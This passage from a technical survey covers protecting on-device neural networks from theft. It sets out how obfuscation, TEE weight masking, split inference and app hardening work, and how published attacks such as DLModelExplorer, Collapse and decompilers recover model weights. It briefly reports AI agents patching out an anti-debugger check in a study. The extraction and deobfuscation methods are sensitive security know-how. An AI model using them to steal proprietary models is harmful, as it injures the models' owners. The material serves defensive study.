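After each change, the runtime still evaluates the three formulas above and gets z = 3. Zhou and colleagues added 30 shortcuts and 30 inert layers to each of ten real models, including MobileNet and two classifiers from Android apps. On 1,000 random inputs per model, the outputs exactly matched those of the original.

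They then tried to recover the models with existing tools. Three programs that convert LiteRT files to other formats had each worked on nine or ten of the unprotected models, and a method that reads the file's contents directly had worked on all ten. Neither approach worked on any of the disguised models. However, any one of the five changes was enough to stop these tools, even adding a few shortcuts that the runtime ignores. The tools are built for standard files, and nobody had adapted them to the disguise, so the test gives little evidence of what a determined person could do.

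The team also tried an attack that searches for the public model most similar to an app's model. The attack identified eight of the ten unprotected models and none of the fully disguised ones. Moving the weights into code reduced the number identified to two, while each of the other changes on its own left it at eight.

Huang and colleagues put ModelObfuscator's overhead at about 1% extra delay, 20% extra memory and 3.2 to 59.8 MB of growth in the app. The original measurements support these figures, but they were made on a workstation, and the delay and memory figures are averages with 20 inert layers. Memory use rose by about a third with 30 layers, the number used for the best structural disguise quoted in the survey. Small models also fare worse than the average. MobileNet's peak memory rose by more than half, from 33.1 to 50.5 MB, although its delay rose only from 62.1 to 63.2 milliseconds.

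### Watching the disguised model run

A year later, *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from a team with the same lead researcher, showed that the disguise hides little once the model is running. Its tool, DLModelExplorer, records each layer's weights as the runtime loads them for a calculation. To find inert layers, the tool makes one layer at a time pass its input straight through and checks whether the final answer changes. It infers what the remaining layers do from their inputs, outputs and weights.

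On the ten models from the earlier study, DLModelExplorer recovered 98.76% of the weights and identified 98.39% of the operators. It also correctly classified 99.89% of the layers as genuine or inert. The process took 5 to 20 minutes per model.

The tool relies on identifying the runtime function that loads the weights, and LiteRT's source code is public. An owner could also disguise the runtime's functions as part of hardening the app.

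### Correcting one layer's weights in another

The same team designed DynaMO so that many of the weights would be wrong even while the model runs. It multiplies one layer's weights and biases by a factor a and a later layer's weights by 1/a. With a = 0.5, the small network becomes:

h₁′ = max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5)

h₂′ = max(0, 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1.5)

z = 4h₁′ − 2h₂′ − 1

For the input (1, 2), h₁′ is 1.5 and h₂′ is 1, half their original values. With the last bias still at −1, z is again 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. The correction is built into the weights 4 and −2, which could equally have come from training, so there is no separate correction step for a thief to find. In deeper networks, the correction can come several layers later, as long as the biases in between are also multiplied by a.

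DynaMO chooses these pairs of layers at random and can include layers it has inserted. An inserted layer that takes part in a correction affects the answer, so an attacker can no longer identify it by making it pass its input through unchanged.

Many phone networks cap each hidden value at 6, which complicates the scaling. Suppose a unit's total is 8, so the original network outputs 6. Scaling the total by a = 0.5 gives 4, which is under the cap, and doubling it later gives 8 instead of 6. DynaMO therefore inserts a layer that doubles the value and applies the cap again, which gives 6. The factor a must also be below 1. If a were 2, a total of 4 would become 8, the cap would cut it to 6, and halving would give 3 instead of 4.

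DynaMO reduced the share of weights that DLModelExplorer recovered to 52.52% on average and 35.71% for MobileNet. DLModelExplorer also misidentified almost every inserted layer as genuine. The models' outputs changed by less than one part in a million, and the average delay on a Xiaomi phone rose from 73.9 to 74.8 milliseconds.

Huang and colleagues report that DynaMO cuts weight extraction from 98.76% to 52.52% while using 28.1% more memory. Both figures are right, but the cut in extraction is relative to models that ModelObfuscator had already disguised, while the memory increase is relative to unprotected models. ModelObfuscator alone used about 25% more memory in the same test, so DynaMO's extra protection added only about 3 percentage points.

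The extraction rate makes DynaMO look stronger than it is. Zhou and colleagues count a weight as recovered only if it is within 0.0001 of the owner's, so 4 and −2 in the example would count as failures. But a thief who copies all the altered weights, along with any inserted layers, has a network that still gives z = 3. The rescaled networks in the discussion of indistinguishability obfuscation had the same property, and this network would be just as useful to a competitor. The test also used an attack tool that was built for ModelObfuscator and that nobody had adapted to DynaMO.

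### Leaving part of the correction out

*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scheme, KeyObf, to make such a copy useless. It splits each correction into two factors and leaves one out of the model. In the small network, the hidden values need doubling before they reach the last layer. The owner could write 2 as 0.1 × 20, put the 0.1 into an inserted layer and keep the 20 secret. Without the 20, the hidden values reach the last layer as 0.15 and 0.1, and z is 0.3 − 0.1 − 1 = −0.8 instead of 3.

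The owner encrypts the secret factors separately for each customer. Each customer has their own key, which should be kept in the device's key store. A new customer needs a new encrypted file of factors but can use the same model.

This protects the model from someone who has only the files. But a paying customer also has a valid key, and the app has to multiply by 20 in ordinary memory. Song and colleagues assume that authorised users don't share their keys and only study the model passively. This excludes the device holder, who is the main threat to a consumer app. In their tests, DLModelExplorer extracted 48.9% of the weights with or without the secret factors, compared with 51.6% for DynaMO and 97.76% for ModelObfuscator.

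In a further test, an attacker without a key tried to find the factors by trial and error. The attacker knew that each factor lay between 10 and 50, had 100 labelled images and could test 2,000 sets of guesses. With ten factors, all three attempts restored at least 90% of the network's accuracy. With 22 factors, one attempt in three succeeded, and with 88 or more, none came close. However, testing 2,000 sets on 100 images takes only about 33 minutes at 10 milliseconds per image, and a real attacker could continue for weeks.

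KeyObf barely affected accuracy on six image networks, but it raised their average running time from 208.65 to 391.31 milliseconds. The secret factors accounted for little more than 1 millisecond of the increase. In the same tests, ModelObfuscator took 335 milliseconds, an increase of 61%, and DynaMO took 388, an increase of 86%. Their designers had measured increases of a few per cent at most. Different networks and hardware may explain part of the gap. An owner should time the disguised model on customers' phones before relying on either set of figures.

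### Replacing the model file with code

All these schemes still ship a model file that an attacker can look for. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Model-less Is the Best Model*, remove it. Their tool, CustomDLCoder, turns a LiteRT model into a C++ program:

1. It reads the model's operators and settings.
2. For each operator, it finds the runtime's source code and keeps only the version for the target processor and number format.
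3. It fills in the weights and settings. Some settings depend on the device, so it tries the plausible combinations until the program's outputs match the original's.
4. It joins the pieces into one program, which the owner compiles and ships with the app.

For the small network, the program would contain little more than the three formulas.

The team used CustomDLCoder to convert 11 models, from a tiny digit classifier to the language model GPT-2, and found no difference in their outputs. A search tool that looks for model files and related keywords found all 11 original models in ordinary apps, and also found them after ModelObfuscator had disguised them. It found none of the CustomDLCoder versions, and the conversion tools had no file to convert.

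The programs also ran faster than the originals, because they skip reading a model file and choosing code for each operator. On a Xiaomi phone, the average delay fell by 24.3% and memory use by 36.0%. MobileNet took 22.8 milliseconds instead of 26.9, and the model and runtime together shrank from 63.4 to 19.3 MB. Memory use fell further on a workstation, by 68.8%. But the original models ran through Python there, so the phone figures are a fairer guide to speed.

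None of the attackers in this evaluation tried to decompile the finished program or watch it run. Zhou and colleagues also recommend code obfuscation, but they don't test how much protection it adds.

### Recovering models from compiled programs

Compilers such as TVM and GLOW also turn neural networks into machine code. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022) introduced BTD, a tool that recovers a network's operators, their connections and dimensions, and the weights from programs compiled for the x86 processors in most PCs.

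*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) extended this to the Arm processors used in phones. The tool combines an ordinary decompiler with a language model, GPT-4o, to identify each operator in the decompiled code. The tool then runs the program to record the weights and how the operators connect. In tests on 96 programs compiled from 12 networks, the team rebuilt nearly identical models from the 88 programs that used full-precision weights, after correcting some errors by hand.

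On the four networks timed, identifying the operators and their settings took between 41 seconds and about five minutes. BTD took between a minute and a half and 72 minutes for the same work. These times exclude initially decompiling the code and rebuilding the model.

The other eight programs used weights rounded to whole numbers, as the invented company's classifier does, and were harder to recover. Out of 1,000 categories, the rebuilt models chose the same one as the originals 72% of the time on average, and 26.4% of the time in the worst case. MobileNet and another small network did worse than two larger ones.

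For some of these rounded models, Li and colleagues had each layer's weights but not the number to multiply them by, a problem that DynaMO and KeyObf create on purpose. The researchers kept the recovered weights fixed and trained only the multipliers, using 5,000 images that the original program had labelled. The resulting models agreed with the originals at least 73% of the time, compared with at most 0.6% when all the weights were trained from scratch on the same images. Similar training might find KeyObf's secret factors more efficiently than the search its designers tried.

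Neither decompiler has been tested on CustomDLCoder's programs, which come from LiteRT's own source code. Still, their results suggest that compiling a model is not enough to hide it. Li and colleagues accept that obfuscating the machine code could defeat their tool, though it might also slow the classifier. They add that the compilers don't directly support obfuscation.

### Must the original model reappear?

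Huang and colleagues raise an objection that applies to all these methods. However an owner transforms or hides the weights, the app must combine the parts into the original function each time it classifies a picture. An attacker who watches this can collect what they need to recover the model.

The objection succeeds as an argument against guaranteed secrecy. DynaMO hides the original weights, but the altered ones already form a working classifier. KeyObf's missing factors must be in memory whenever the classifier runs. An owner could keep a necessary factor inside a TEE, but the protection would then no longer rely on software alone.

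An owner may not need a guarantee, however, because a thief will give up if the work costs more than the model is worth. The survey of Android apps by Sun and colleagues put the cost of five engineers at $725,000 a year, or $145,000 each. The invented company expects to lose $200,000 in yearly sales to a competitor that has its classifier, and a stolen copy is out of date after 12 months. Suppose the competitor assigns one engineer on release day and succeeds after a fraction t of the year. The work costs $145,000 × t, and the copy brings in $200,000 × (1 − t). Cost and revenue are equal when t is about 0.58, so the disguise would have to hold for about seven months to make the theft unprofitable.

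The published measurements fall far short of that. DLModelExplorer needed at most 20 minutes per model. Writing such a tool takes much longer, though none of these studies reports how long. But once one attacker has written it, others can use it on every app with the same disguise. An owner who privately changes a published scheme may force an attacker to redo some of the work. Obfuscation therefore still has some value despite the objection, but it only delays attackers, and the published schemes seem to do very little to delay someone who already has the right tool.

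### A limited disguise for the scam classifier

The invented company goes through its list of assets to see what a full disguise would protect:

| Asset | Effect of disguising the model |
|---|---|
| Training images and labels | None, because they never leave the company's servers |
| Weights | More work for a thief |
| Structure | Harder to tell which public model the company started from |
| Scam-phrase list | None, because it sits outside the network |
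| Threshold | Little, because scammers can see whether the warning appears |
| Knowledge of errors | None, because anyone can try pictures in the app |

Hiding which public base model the classifier uses would inconvenience an evader who wants to practise on that model. The evader could still try the most popular machine-learning models for phones one by one, or train a surrogate on the app's outputs.

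DynaMO's scaling would do almost nothing to protect this company's model, because the model's weights are 8-bit whole numbers. A model file of this kind usually stores the whole numbers with one scale for each group of them. Weights of 1.00 and −0.50 might be stored as 100 and −50 with a scale of 0.01. If DynaMO halves the weights to 0.50 and −0.25, the usual rounding method stores 100 and −50 again and changes only the scale, to 0.005, so the thief would find the same 4 million whole numbers.

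ModelObfuscator and CustomDLCoder move the weights into compiled code, which conflicts with the company's plans to encrypt the model file and to send customers corrections as data files. Weights in the app's code would need separate encryption. The company would also have to compile and ship new code for every correction to the classifier, and it values fast corrections more than disguised weights.

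The company therefore keeps its weights in the encrypted file and limits the disguise to renaming the operators, falsifying the output lengths and adding a few inert layers. Its build script randomizes these changes for each release. A thief who copies the decrypted file from memory can't open it with the usual converters, but can still read the weights with some effort and perhaps match them to the public base model. Renamed operators may fail to run on a phone's NPU, which is built for standard ones, so the company first checks that its classifier is fast enough on the main processor.

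Maintaining the modified runtime costs an estimated $1,500 a year. The company guesses that the disguise lowers the yearly chance of theft from 7% to 6%, which would reduce the expected yearly loss from $14,000 to $12,000.

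## Keeping part of the model off the exposed hardware

A disguised model still contains everything the device holder needs to classify a picture. The model's owner could instead withhold a small part of it and ship only the rest, hoping the rest is useless on its own. The withheld part is still needed for every classification, so it has to run somewhere the device holder can't read, such as a TEE on the same device. Where apps have no usable TEE, as on the invented company's phones, it has to run on the owner's server.

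Owners split a model rather than put all of it in a TEE because TEEs are slow. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that running a whole network in a TEE can be up to 50 times slower than running it on a graphics processor. In a split design, the graphics processor or NPU does the heavy arithmetic unprotected, and the TEE does as little as possible.

### Withholding some of the layers

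The simplest designs put a few layers or weights in the TEE and leave the others readable. Li and colleagues attacked five published systems, which shield the first, middle or last layers, the largest weights, or the non-linear steps between layers. They combined the exposed weights with a public model and trained the result on the app's answers, using a number of queries below 1% of the number of original training examples.

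When part of the model was protected, the stolen copies were on average 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies made without any of the exposed weights, compared with 4.57 times when nothing was protected. In one test on ResNet18, a network that sorted images into ten categories, the attacker's copy was 95.9% accurate with no protection, 87.6% with the last layers in the trusted execution environment (TEE), and 19.9% with the whole network in the TEE.

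Withholding more layers helps, but four of the systems had to run between 82% and 97% of the computation inside the TEE, on average, to reduce theft to the level of a fully shielded network. Li and colleagues attribute this to the owner training the whole network on private data before dividing it, so that every layer already contains some of the information the owner wants to hide.

### The algebra of weight masking

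Weight masking hides the weights of every layer. The TEE gives the exposed processor altered weights to multiply with, then corrects the result using a small secret.

A layer with input X and weights W computes XW. The TEE could mask the weights by adding a table of random numbers, R. The exposed processor would return X(W + R), which equals XW + XR, and the TEE would subtract XR. This hides W very well, but computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, so the TEE might as well have computed XW itself. Practical schemes therefore use masks with a simple structure, so that the correction takes little computation.

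Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed in September 2026 that seven published schemes use only four kinds of mask:

| Mask | What it does to W | How the TEE corrects the result | Schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, Π | Shuffles the columns | Puts the outputs back in order | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak |
| Scaling, D | Multiplies each column by its own number | Divides each output by that number | Soter, TSQP, ArrowCloak |
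| Sparse mask, S | Changes a few scattered weights | Subtracts XS, which takes little work because S is mostly zeros | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
| Low-rank mask, L | Adds multiples of a few shared columns | Subtracts XL, using two narrow tables | LoRO, ArrowCloak |

An owner who uses all four gives the exposed processor

(W + S + L)DΠ.

Stacking more masks of the same kinds doesn't produce a new kind of mask. Two shuffles in a row amount to one shuffle, two scalings amount to one scaling, and the sum of two sparse masks is still sparse. Zhou and colleagues prove that every computationally practical combination of the four reduces to this formula, so an attack on the formula threatens all seven schemes.

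A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how masking works. Its weight columns are (1, 3) and (2, 4), so the input (1, 1) gives the outputs 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6. The TEE multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps them, so the exposed processor receives (10, 20) and (2, 6). For the same input, it returns 30 and 8. The TEE swaps these back to 8 and 30, then divides by 2 and 5 to get 4 and 6.

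The columns have new lengths and positions, but they still point in the same directions. The second number is twice the first in both (2, 4) and (10, 20), and three times the first in both (1, 3) and (2, 6).

Suppose the owner started from a public model in which the same columns were (1.1, 2.9) and (2.1, 3.9). Their ratios are 2.64 and 1.86, so an attacker can guess that (2, 6) belongs with the first column and (10, 20) with the second. The attacker then shrinks each exposed column to the length of its public counterpart and gets (0.98, 2.94) and (1.98, 3.96), which are closer to the private weights than the public columns were. The ArrowMatch attack works this way on real language models and then uses the app's answers to correct the lengths.

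### ArrowCloak and its shared direction

ArrowCloak, from the same team as ArrowMatch, is designed to stop that attack. It changes the direction of each column by adding a different multiple of one secret vector.

In the small example, suppose the secret vector is (1, 5). The TEE subtracts it once from (2, 6), which gives (1, 1), and adds it twice to (10, 20), which gives (12, 30). The ratios are now 1 and 2.5, and an attacker who compares them with 2.64 and 1.86 matches both columns incorrectly. The correction still takes little computation. For the input (1, 1), the secret vector contributes 1 + 5 = 6. The exposed processor returns 2 and 42, and the TEE computes (2 + 6) / 2 = 4 and (42 − 12) / 5 = 6.

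However, all the added material points in the same direction. If an attacker can find that direction and ignore it, the rest of each column contains none of the added material. With two numbers per column, this leaves little to compare, but BERT-Base, a language model often used in these tests, has columns of 768 numbers, so 767 dimensions remain.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, rebuilt protected classifiers without querying them, using only the public model and one set of masked weights. Across six combinations of model and task, they matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs.

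ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors, one of the problems behind indistinguishability obfuscation. Liu and colleagues found that the designers had argued in the wrong direction. They had rewritten their scheme to resemble the hard problem, but a proof must show that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve that problem. The rounding step also introduced a factor that made the two sides of the equation unequal.

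An owner could use more secret vectors. With 64 of them on BERT-Base, the rebuilt model agreed with the original 95.5% of the time. With 512, agreement fell to 48%, which is no better than chance because the task was to label reviews positive or negative. But correcting for 512 vectors defeats the purpose of masking, because it takes the TEE more work than running the unmasked layer. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the correction takes 512 × (768 + 768) = 786,432 multiplications per input row, while the unmasked layer takes 589,824.

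### The Collapse attack

Zhou and colleagues built an attack called Collapse for the combined formula. It assumes that the device holder:

- can read everything outside the TEE, but can't break into the TEE
- knows which public model the owner started from
- has recorded several differently masked versions of the same weights
- can label a set of examples no larger than 1% of the original training set by querying the app.

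For the review-labelling task, 1% is about 670 examples. Many schemes supply the recordings themselves, because they change their masks regularly as a precaution.

Each mask leaves some information about the weights exposed. Shuffling and scaling preserve directions, a sparse mask leaves most values unchanged, and a low-rank mask affects only a few of the hundreds of dimensions. Collapse compares the recordings to work out which columns correspond and to separate the fixed weights from the changing low-rank masks. It then matches the columns to the public model, replaces the few values that look altered with public ones, and trains briefly on the labelled examples.

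The attack counts as successful if the copy's accuracy is within five percentage points of the original's. Zhou and colleagues tested it on five of the seven schemes and on the full combination, using ten pairings of model and task. The copies averaged between 90.0% and 90.6% accuracy, depending on the scheme. An attacker with the unmasked weights reached 91.1%, and one with only the public model and the same examples reached 62.5%. None of the 60 copies was more than three points less accurate than its unmasked counterpart.

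Each result comes from a single run, and the tests covered only the weight transformations, not each research team's complete system. TSQP was designed for networks with rounded weights, like the invented company's, and also trains the exposed model to look unlike the original. The tests may understate how much that training helps. All the models were transformers, the type of network behind language models, although one classified images. These limitations are unlikely to explain the leak in the four schemes that rely on a single mask, because it comes from the algebra and not from a flaw in the software.

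Changing the masks more often can weaken the protection, because each change gives the attacker another masked version of the same weights to compare. Keeping the same mask doesn't protect ArrowCloak either, since Liu and colleagues needed only one version for their attack.

Zhou and colleagues also propose two new masks. One turns each exposed column into a mixture of two original columns, so that no single direction is preserved, and the other mixes the rows as well. Against these masks, Collapse averaged 62.2%, about the same as an attacker who ignores the exposed weights. But on one small language model, the copy reached 66.9% on the review task, compared with 51.2% without the exposed weights.

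The team does not claim that the new masks are secure in general. They ran Collapse without adapting it to the new masks and leave adapted attacks to later work. ArrowCloak also looked strong until somebody designed an attack for it, so an owner should wait until adapted attacks have been tried on the new masks before relying on them.

The method is also slow. In the team's prototype, one of BERT-Base's 12 blocks took 923 milliseconds with ArrowCloak and 903 with the new masks. The graphics processor accounted for about 6 and 5 milliseconds of those totals, respectively. Nearly all the rest went on masking, moving data in and out of the TEE, and correcting results. The prototype ran Python inside the TEE, so a commercial version should be much faster, but a small classifier has little heavy arithmetic to offload to the graphics processor.

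### Training the private part separately

Li and colleagues avoid masking private weights by never exposing any. Their system, TEESlice, reverses the usual order and divides the network before training it:

1. The owner takes a public model as the backbone and freezes its weights.
2. The owner attaches many small extra layers, called slices, that run alongside the backbone's layers, and trains only these on the private data.
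3. A program repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the others, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of a conventionally trained model's.
4. On the customer's device, the TEE runs the remaining slices and the backbone's non-linear steps, while the graphics processor runs the rest of the backbone.

A device holder who copies everything outside the TEE gets a model that anyone can download. On average, the TEE did 3.44% of the computation. In the ResNet18 test described above, the attacker's copy reached 31.4% accuracy, compared with 87.6% when the TEE shielded the last layers.

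That is still more than the 19.9% for a fully shielded network. Across all 20 tests, copies of TEESlice models were 1.32 times as accurate as copies of fully shielded ones, so the claim of equal security is slightly too strong. The comparison also assumes an attacker who makes few queries. Someone with the app on their own phone can make tens of thousands, and TEESlice isn't designed to prevent the copying this allows.

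The intermediate values that pass between the TEE and the graphics processor need protection too, because they depend on what the slices compute. TEESlice adds random numbers to each set of values before it leaves the TEE and later subtracts their effect, which it has computed in advance. It must use new numbers each time, because if the TEE adds the same r to two values, h₁ and h₂, the device holder can subtract one result from the other and get h₁ − h₂. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) found that several systems reuse a fixed set of precomputed secrets to save time, and showed how to exploit this by comparing queries.

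Newer designs again mask private weights. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) protects image networks, whose layers consist of small filters called kernels. It subtracts a secret combination of random kernels from each real kernel, adds decoys, and shuffles them all. The TEE stores the combination and the correct order. The protected networks were as accurate as the originals and ran at 71% of the speed of an unmasked baseline, compared with 56% for an earlier scheme, GroupCover.

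Zheng and colleagues report that stolen copies were 0.56 times as accurate as copies made by querying alone. The attacker did worse by using the exposed weights but could have discarded them and started from a public model, so the figure doesn't show better than perfect protection. The efficient version of the scheme also subtracts the same combination from every kernel in a layer, which resembles the shared direction that undid ArrowCloak. The paper is plainly a draft, since its abstract still contains a reminder to replace a performance figure with the real one.

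In *Amulet* (2025), the TEE exchanges data with the rest of the device only twice, once before the calculation and once after it. Running a model this way takes up to 4.8 times as long as running it on an unprotected graphics processor. Amulet's designers offer a proof that the masked weights reveal nothing about the originals. ArrowCloak's history is a reason to have outsiders check that proof. Collapse's designers did not include Amulet in their tests.

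### Holding the missing part on a server

Without a TEE, the owner can run part of the model on their own server, which the device holder can't inspect. This is called split inference. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), developed at Microsoft, applies it to language models. *SLIP* uses singular value decomposition, which writes a table of weights as a sum of simple tables in order of importance. The server keeps the k most important tables from selected layers, and the device gets the rest.

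If the server keeps k components of a layer with n inputs and m outputs, it does k(n + m) multiplications and the device does nm. For example, if a layer of the scam classifier has 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs and the server keeps 20 components, the server does 51,200 multiplications and the device does about 1.64 million.

Withholding even a very small part of the model can matter. In tests on three language models, removing fewer than ten components from certain layers in a single block ruined the model's ability to predict text. Further training on public data restored some of what was missing, and Refael and colleagues recommend leaving less of the model on the device to limit this recovery.

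The SLIP paper did not test a model that its owner had adapted from a public one. The hypothetical company's competitor could replace the missing components of such a model with the corresponding ones from the public original, which may be close to the private ones. SLIP also divides the model after training, an approach that failed in Li and colleagues' tests.

### What repeated queries reveal

A plain split lets a device holder recover the withheld part after enough queries. By observing a layer's inputs and outputs, the device holder can solve for its weights with the method that recovers a linear classifier from its scores, then subtract the device's share to find the server's. A layer with 1,280 inputs takes 1,280 suitable queries.

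SLIP therefore hides the values that pass between layers. Suppose the device holds the weight 3 and the true input is 5. The server adds a random number, say 20, and sends 25. The device multiplies this by its weight and returns 75. The server then subtracts 60, which it computed beforehand as 3 × 20, to get the correct output of 15. In the real protocol, numbers wrap around at a large prime, so the masked input is equally likely to be any number below that prime and reveals nothing about the true input.

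*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) proves that a device that follows this protocol learns nothing from the messages beyond the final answer. It also gives the server a way to catch a device that returns false results. The proof assumes that the device's share of the weights is no help to a thief, which is in doubt for an adapted public model.

In the proof, the server also hides the values between all the layers. The 2024 version splits only some layers, and when the next layer runs entirely on the device, the server sends that layer's input unmasked. Whoever controls the device can then see both the input and the output of the withheld layers, and can attack them as if they were a small classifier. An owner who withholds only a few layers should choose the last ones and return only the label.

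Masking also removes most of the saving. The server has to prepare a new mask for every picture, and for the layer described above, each mask takes another 1.64 million multiplications, as many as the device performs. The server can prepare masks when it is idle, which shortens the customer's wait, but its total work is no less than if it ran the layer itself.

### Bandwidth, delay and lost connections

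Every exchange with a server requires a network round trip, whereas a TEE is on the same device. If a round trip takes 60 milliseconds and the neural network needs the server at ten separate points, the customer waits at least 600 milliseconds. TEESlice would be even slower if a server replaced its TEE, because the non-linear steps after each backbone layer also run on the trusted side. With 50 such layers, the round trips would take about three seconds.

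Splitting an image network near its start also uses a lot of data. An early layer might produce 16 values at each of 112 by 112 positions, or 200,704 numbers. At four bytes each, that is 0.8 MB, over five times the size of the uncompressed picture. It would be better to upload the picture and let the server classify it. Later layers produce far fewer numbers, so a single split uses little data only if it is near the end.

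A split classifier stops working when the connection fails. The app can't fall back on a complete local copy, because the device holder could get that copy by switching off the network. The app has to use a weaker classifier that the model's owner is willing to expose, or show no warning.

### Computing on encrypted weights

Some encryption schemes allow limited calculation on encrypted numbers. In the Paillier cryptosystem, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum, and raising an encrypted number to the power x multiplies the underlying number by x. The owner can therefore ship encrypted weights, let the device calculate with them, and decrypt only the result.

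Take the linear classifier from earlier, with weights 2 and 3 and a bias of −1, and write E(2) for the encryption of 2. For the input (1, 2), the device computes

E(2)¹ × E(3)² × E(−1) = E(2 + 6 − 1) = E(7).

The device sends E(7), the encrypted form of 7, to the owner's server, which decrypts it, compares 7 with the threshold and returns a label. This hides the weights from the device and the input from the owner, so it protects the customer's privacy better than sending intermediate values.

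At a common key size, each encrypted number takes 512 bytes, so the company's 4 million weights would grow from 4 MB to about 2 GB unless it packed several weights into each number. Paillier also can't apply ReLU, so the computation would need the server after every layer. Fully homomorphic encryption can evaluate whole networks but needs far more computation than Paillier. Refael and colleagues add that most research in this field aims to protect users' data, not the model.

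A last layer with 1,280 weights is more realistic, at about 0.66 MB. But the server can't verify that an encrypted number comes from a real picture. An attacker could send a single encrypted weight, minus a chosen constant, and learn from the label whether the weight is above or below that constant. Each query halves the possible range, so the attacker needs about eight queries for an 8-bit weight and some 10,000 for the whole layer, fewer than the 25,600 labels needed to extract the same layer using ordinary pictures. The owner would have to require proof that each calculation was done correctly, which adds more overhead.

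### One split for the scam classifier

The company prices the cheapest split that exposes nothing private. It would leave its public base model unchanged on the device and train a new final part on the 1,280 features the base produces. This part has 256 hidden units and about 328,000 weights, and it stays on the server. The app sends the features, one byte each, and gets back a label. All the figures for this plan are invented:

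| Item | Whole classifier on the device | Final part on the server |
|---|---:|---:|
| Delay per picture | 10 ms | 70 ms |
| Data sent per picture, with overhead | None | 2 KB |
| Data sent per year, at 2 million pictures a day | None | 1.5 TB |
| Scams caught in testing | 93% | 90% |
| Pictures checked without a connection | All | None |
| Yearly chance of theft | 6% | 3% |
| Expected yearly loss from theft | $12,000 | $6,000 |
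| Yearly cost of protection | $4,500 | $12,000 |

The $4,500 pays for the key server and the disguise. The company could drop both if its app contained only a public model. The $12,000 covers two small servers and their maintenance.

Theft is still possible, because a competitor can train a surrogate on the server's answers. The server can enforce the limit of 200 pictures a day considered earlier, but a competitor with ten accounts could still collect 60,000 answers in a month.

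Theft and protection together would cost $18,000 a year with the split and $16,500 without it. If the split lowered the chance of theft to 2%, it would save $500 a year. But that doesn't count the extra missed scams or the customers who get no warning when they are offline. The features also describe what a picture shows, so the company could no longer advertise that nothing leaves the phone. It decides to keep the whole classifier on the device for now.

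## Hardening the app and testing how long it holds

The invented company's app contains a loader, the code that obtains the file key, decrypts the model and hands it to the runtime. An attacker who understands the loader knows when and where the decrypted weights appear. App hardening makes this code harder to read and observe by combining obfuscation with runtime checks for debuggers, emulators and tampering. Unlike the disguises described earlier, which change the network, hardening changes the program around it.

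### Four code transformations

An attacker usually begins with a decompiler, which turns an app's machine code back into something close to readable source code. An obfuscator makes that output harder to follow.

Control-flow flattening hides the order of a program's steps. A loader normally fetches the key, decrypts the model and loads it, one step after another. A flattened loader puts the steps into a loop in arbitrary order, and a number called the state selects the next one:

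```
state = 4
repeat:
    if state is 1: load the model and stop
    if state is 7: decrypt the model, then set state to 1
    if state is 4: fetch the key, then set state to 7
```

The steps still run in the right order, but a reader has to follow the state to work out that order, which is easy with three steps and very tedious with several hundred.

An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome the developer knows but someone reading the code can't easily see. For example, n(n + 1) is even for any whole number n, because one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. The developer can make the program run the real decryption code if n(n + 1) is even and convincing junk code if it is odd. The junk never runs, but an attacker may spend hours reading it. The developer can also use this fact to disguise the state in the loop, by writing 7 as 7 + (n(n + 1) mod 2).

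Mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions combine ordinary arithmetic with operations on single bits. For example, x + y always equals

(x ⊕ y) + 2(x ∧ y),

where ⊕ gives 1 wherever the two bits differ and ∧ gives 1 wherever both are 1. If x is 5 (101 in binary) and y is 3 (011), then x ⊕ y is 110, or 6, and x ∧ y is 001, or 1. The total is 6 + 2 = 8. An obfuscator can apply rules like this over and over until a single addition fills a page. It can also hide a constant. If ¬ flips every bit, (x ∧ 12) + (¬x ∧ 12) is 12 whatever x is.

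Virtualization replaces machine code with instructions for an invented processor and adds an interpreter to run them. The app's threshold check might become the list 41, 7, 19, where 41 means "take the score", 7 means "subtract the threshold" and 19 means "show a warning unless the result is negative". The decompiler shows only the interpreter, so an attacker has to work out what each number means before reading the program itself. The company can change the numbers in every release.

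Developers often combine these methods. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) illustrates this with a short sorting routine. After three transformations, its two nested loops become a long flattened sequence full of false branches.

All four methods slow the code down. Virtualization usually slows it most, because the interpreter needs many real instructions for each invented one. If virtualized code ran 50 times slower, a loader that took 2 milliseconds would take 100, but only once each time the app starts. Classifying each picture would take half a second instead of 10 milliseconds. It therefore makes sense to obfuscate the loader but not the network's arithmetic.

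### Checks while the app runs

An attacker who can't read the code can still run it and watch what happens. Runtime checks try to detect this:

- A debugger lets someone pause a program and inspect its memory. Operating systems usually let only one debugger control a program at a time, so an app can try to take that role itself. If it fails, a debugger may already be attached.
- An emulator rarely imitates a phone perfectly. The app can look for details that it gets wrong, such as motion sensors that never change.
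- An attacker may alter the app to remove a check. The app can hash its own code as it runs and compare the result with the hash of the genuine version.

The app then has to act on the result. *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, describes a program that exited when it found a debugger. In testing, AI agents, which are language models that can run tools and act on the output, altered the program to skip the check and carried on.

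A stronger design computes the decryption key from the check's result, so an attacker has no such decision to remove. Suppose the correct key is 9, and a check gives 0 on an ordinary phone and 1 in an emulator. The app adds the result to a stored 9 and uses the total as its key. In an emulator the key is 10, and decryption fails without any visible test for emulators. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues built a protection suite around this principle in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026). Quarkslab, a security company that sells app protection, also recommends it.

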